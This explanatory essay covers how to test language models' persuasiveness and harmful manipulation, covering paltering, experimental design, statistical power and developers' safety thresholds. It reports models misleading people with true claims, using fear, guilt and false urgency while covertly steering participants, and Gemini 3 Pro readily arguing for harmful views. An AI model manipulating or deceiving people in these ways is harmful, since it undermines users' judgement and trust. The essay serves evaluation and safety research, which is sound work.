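Fact-checking every sentence would not solve the problem, because a model can mislead people with true claims, which is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully report how many people died in the month after a vaccination but leave out that about as many would have died anyway. That number of deaths would be just as likely if the vaccine were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader has no reason to change their mind.

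Costello and colleagues think that GPT-4o paltered, or misled people with true statements, when they told it to be accurate. Even in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 5 points. A critic could catch paltering by asking what else might explain the figures and what the argument had left out.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

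Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* quotes democratic theory's ideal of persuasion, the "unforced force of the better argument". In rational persuasion, a speaker gives people reasons that bear on the question and lets them judge for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, as a photograph chosen to cause panic might, or gives them bad information, as an invented study does.

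Whether persuasion is manipulation depends partly on what the speaker did, not only on what happens in the listener's mind. Suppose a reader can't tell a real study from an invented one. The reader should give both the same likelihood ratio and will change their mind by the same amount, and their reasoning may be faultless in both cases. Using the invented study is manipulation, but comparing the reader's ratings before and after won't reveal that.

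The main objection to treating actual effect as a measure of good argument is that a sound argument and a persuasive falsehood can get the same score in an experiment. This matters most when a developer trains a model to maximise the effect.

One way to look for manipulation is to ask whether people would keep a new belief if they knew how they got it. Costello and colleagues did something close to this. After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants were told that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth, corrections left the effect of arguing against a theory intact. This is what one would expect if the effect of arguing for a theory depended on falsehoods and the effect of arguing against one didn't.

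But the corrections were also persuasive conversations, and they did more than cancel the false claims, since belief fell below its starting point. A skilled enough model might also talk people out of a true belief by "correcting" it.

Testing by disclosing a chatbot's instructions has a similar weakness. On the British policy issues described earlier, a card revealing the chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive. Some people may have realised they were being manipulated, but others may have discounted sound arguments because they distrusted the motive. Someone would still have to read the conversations and judge the arguments to find out which happened.

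## How should a test of a model's persuasiveness be built?

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new language model, whether it is more persuasive than the old one. A model judge could compare the two in an hour, while an experiment would take several weeks and thousands of participants. Which test the developer needs depends on what it wants to claim from the result.

### State the claim first

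The developer should begin by writing down the claim, because different claims need different measures and comparisons.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| People find its arguments more convincing | Ratings, or choices between two texts | Texts by the old model on the same issues |
| It changes more minds | Opinions on the issue | People who talked to the old model |
| It gets more people to act | Donations, signatures or other actions | People who talked to the old model |
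| It argues better | Accuracy checks and critics' scores | The old model's arguments, with the authorship hidden |
| It is too weak to be dangerous | Opinions and actions, with the model trying its hardest | A limit fixed in advance |

"More persuasive" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the new model moves British adults' opinions further than the old one does in a ten-minute text conversation about national policy. The result would support only that claim.

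The developer should also choose one main outcome before seeing any data. Measuring three outcomes at two points in time produces six results. If these were independent, two equally persuasive models would differ significantly on at least one of them by chance about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

After the test, the developer should publish the average, the standard deviation and the number of people for each group. Hölbling and colleagues left four studies out of their meta-analysis because they couldn't get enough figures to calculate an effect size, even after writing to the researchers who ran them.

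### Choose a comparison

To measure a model's total effect, the developer needs a control group that has an unrelated conversation or none at all. Comparing the model with human persuaders shows whether it can do more than a campaign already can, but only if those persuaders are as skilled as the campaign's own staff.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one is convenient but can hide gradual change. If each model moves opinions one point further than the last, the difference may be too small to be significant in any single test, but after five releases it adds up to five points. Including the same kind of control group in every test would reveal the trend.

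*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared a model with written arguments. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. About a third turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which was secretly trying to move them in a particular direction.

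This design estimates how much more the model persuades people than a few written arguments (the cards) do, so the result depends on how good the cards are. It doesn't measure the model's total effect. The model had the least advantage on health, where one version of it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. A control group that saw neither the cards nor the model would have shown whether the model was weak on health or the cards were strong.

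### One message can't represent a model

Suppose each model writes one letter about organ donation, and the new model's letter raises support by three points more. The new model may be more persuasive, or it may just have written an unusually good letter. Recruiting more readers would measure the difference between these two letters more precisely, but it wouldn't show how persuasive the models' other letters would be.

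Jackson and Jacobs (1983) raised this problem in *Generalizing about Messages*. They wanted researchers to use several messages for each treatment and to treat the differences among those messages as random variation, as *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999) explains. On this view, an experimenter samples messages just as a pollster samples voters. An analysis that ignores this variation can support conclusions about the tested messages, but not about others of the same type.

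One alternative is to run many single-message experiments and combine them later in a meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares the two approaches and concludes that using several messages in each experiment is more dependable, efficient and practical. With language models, the developer may also replace the model before anyone has run enough experiments to combine.

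The developer should draw issues at random from a list and have both models write about each one. It should use the first text each model produces, because picking the best of ten would also test the person choosing. A campaign would probably pick the best text, so a test of what campaigns can achieve might allow picking, but only if it does so for both models.

In a conversation, every participant sees a different text, so the result doesn't depend on a single text. But if all the conversations are about the same policy, or all use the same instructions to the model, the result may depend on that policy or those instructions. The developer still needs to test a sample of policies and instructions.

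### How many people and how many messages?

Say the developer measures opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and wants to be able to detect a difference of *d* = 0.10, or 2.5 points. The usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is 15.68 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. With the adjustment for initial opinions described earlier, about 565 per group could be enough.

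However, the formula assumes that all of a model's messages are equally persuasive. Suppose instead that their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible given that campaign advertisements in the 2018 American elections varied by 1.4 points. If each model writes *m* messages, the standard error of the difference between the models from this source alone is

√(2²/*m* + 2²/*m*)

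Sampling messages gives a standard error of 1.41 points with 4 messages each and 0.40 with 50. Sampling people adds a standard error of 25 × √(2/1,570), or 0.89 points. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Messages per model | Standard error from messages | Combined standard error | Margin of error | False alarms if the analyst ignores messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
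| 1 | 2.83 | 2.97 | ±5.8 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.67 | ±3.3 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.98 | ±1.9 | 7% |

The last column shows the chance of finding a "significant" difference between two models that are equally persuasive on average, if the analyst counts only the uncertainty from sampling people. This chance should be 5%, but with one message per model it is more than 50%.

More people can't make up for too few messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.5-point difference, the developer needs a combined standard error of at most about 0.89. With four messages per model, the messages alone contribute 1.41, which is already too high. The developer needs at least 11 messages per model, however many people take part. With 50 messages, about 1,960 people per group are enough.

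These figures are slightly optimistic for small numbers of messages, because the analyst also has to estimate how much the messages vary. On the other hand, if both models write about the same issues, the analyst can compare the models issue by issue, which removes the variation that arises because some issues are easier to argue about than others.

### Measure opinions, actions and how long they last

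Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then offered them ways to act on it. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus, worth £3 in Britain, to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could invest extra bonus money in their chosen funds, and in the health experiments, they could exchange some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups and investments were invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end. But participants believed they were spending real money, so these actions are more informative than a statement of intention.

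The researchers counted people who initially disagreed with the model as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. This discards information about how far opinions moved, since someone who went from 49 to 51 counted but someone who went from 5 to 45 did not. Reporting the average change in points as well would show the size of the shift.

A scale's upper limit can also hide differences between models, which researchers call a ceiling effect. On a 100-point scale, someone who already scores 95 can move up by only 5 points. If the old model would have moved such people by 8 points and the new one by 12, both will appear to have moved them by 5. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing issues on which most people are near the middle and by having the models argue for a policy in half the conversations and against it in the other half.

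Participants may also give the answer they think is expected, which is called a demand effect. As with politeness in Anthropic's test, this matters less when comparing two persuaders than when comparing a persuasive conversation with an unrelated one. A cover story can help. In the finance and health experiments, people thought they were trying out a new AI platform.

The developer should ask for opinions again at least a month later. Nearly all of the AI's effect in the experiments with debaters and canvassers had disappeared within ten months, and two models with equal immediate effects could differ after a month. The follow-up should include the control group, since news can change everyone's opinion. The developer should also report how many people from each group answered, because if people who disliked the new model are less likely to return, its lasting effect will look too large.

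### Score the arguments separately

Suppose an old model and a new one both move opinions by 6 points, but 95% of the new model's claims are accurate, compared with 70% of the old one's. A single "persuasion score" would hide this difference in accuracy, which is the main reason to prefer the new model.

To measure argument quality, the developer can take a random sample of conversations, have fact-checkers rate each claim, and then have critics judge the arguments by the criteria described earlier. The critics shouldn't know which model wrote an argument or whether it changed anyone's mind. At least two critics should score each argument so that the developer can report how often they agree.

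Akbulut and colleagues made a similar separation. They measured opinions and actions, and also counted the model's use of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and a false sense of urgency. In one version of the experiment, they instructed the model to use such tactics. In another, they only gave it a goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards, but their persuasiveness did not differ significantly.

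A count of manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. The tactics may have put people off, or the model may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so they can't tell which from the data. Counting manipulative tactics is still worthwhile, because frightening or deceiving people is wrong even when it doesn't work.

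### When is a cheap test good enough?

Ratings and model judges are useful for deciding what to test on people. A developer might have 60 sets of instructions for making a model persuasive but only enough money to test six. A judge can choose the six if its rankings have matched actual effects in an earlier experiment with about 30 or more similar messages. A correlation across individual readers would not be enough. The developer should also test a few of the rejected sets, chosen at random. If these work as well as the six, the judge isn't helping.

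Software can also be used to count features of a text, as long as someone has checked it against human readers. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against 5,401 human annotations of 499 replies. They did this only for conversations about public policy, so they didn't use the software on health or finance. They also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than with real people, so even a simple count can be misleading if the conversations are artificial.

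Software can also record whether a model agrees to write harmful persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade users of clearly harmful views in fewer than 10% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried. This test measures only a model's willingness to persuade, so a model that refuses might still be very persuasive if someone got around its safeguards.

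A test that doesn't measure the effect on people can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a judge underrates emotional appeals, for example, a model that persuades people with them will get a low score and appear safe. To rule out a dangerous capability, the developer has to measure the effect on people when the model is at its most persuasive, with the best instructions available and no refusals.

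Even then, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Suppose a developer decided in advance to add safeguards if the new model's lead over the old one could be 3 points or more. With 50 messages per model and 1,570 people per group, the developer finds a lead of 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.9. The lead could easily be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 3.4 points. With the same lead but 200 messages per model and 6,000 people per group, the margin would be about 1 point, and the developer could conclude that the lead is probably below 3 points.

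### Paid participants and ordinary users

Participants in these experiments have agreed to discuss an assigned subject with a chatbot and are paid to continue, whereas ordinary users can change the subject or leave. King (2026) acknowledges in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

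The total effect depends on how many people have such a conversation and how much it persuades them. If a conversation moves people by 5 points but only 2% of users have one, the average effect across all users is 0.1 points. The developer could estimate this average directly by giving people free access to either a persuasive or an ordinary chatbot for some weeks, then comparing everyone in the two groups, including people who never mentioned the issue. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot did roughly this and found a very small effect.

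A field experiment is needed to find out what a model is doing to public opinion, but it only measures the effect of one chatbot on people who use it in today's circumstances. A campaign might find a way to start far more conversations, so the experiment with paid participants is still needed to find out what the model is capable of.

The results of a test also depend on its audience. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed significant differences in how often people changed their minds or acted. A test on British volunteers is therefore weak evidence about users elsewhere.

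### What developers and regulators measure

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most detailed published threshold for harmful manipulation. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because such harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

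The threshold depends on actual effects, since a model must change both beliefs and behaviour to reach it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested for this in an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and others read cards with common arguments. Google measured changes of opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. It also counted manipulative tactics, but based its decision mainly on whether people changed, because the threshold concerns what a model can do if misused.

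Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people more than the cards did on most measures. It used more manipulative tactics than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more persuasive. Google concluded that the model was well below its "alert threshold", a lower level meant to give early warning. Google didn't state in the report how large an effect would reach that threshold, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

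The comparison with the older model is also weak evidence that persuasiveness hadn't increased. At most 421 people talked to each model, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the one in the worked example. The later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro had its largest advantage over the cards in finance, which petitions and donations to a cause don't cover.

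Google still assesses manipulation in its newer models. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model, released in 2026, was approaching Google's thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, but it did not list manipulation among them.

iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion and manipulation risks before releasing its models and chose to monitor for manipulation afterwards. Monitoring covers real users, but it has no control group, and people who have been manipulated may not know they have anything to report. It can therefore uncover a propaganda campaign without showing whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

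Anthropic's 2024 test measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed, but the company presented the test as research, not as a threshold for releasing models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with cybersecurity and weapons, among the potentially dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

Akbulut and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

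Researchers can't directly test whether a model can cause significant harm, because it would be unethical to cause such harm to participants. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes instead, such as part of a £3 bonus. To apply the European standard, or Google's condition of harm on a severe scale, someone has to judge whether a model that can persuade people to give up a pound or two could also persuade them to give up their savings.
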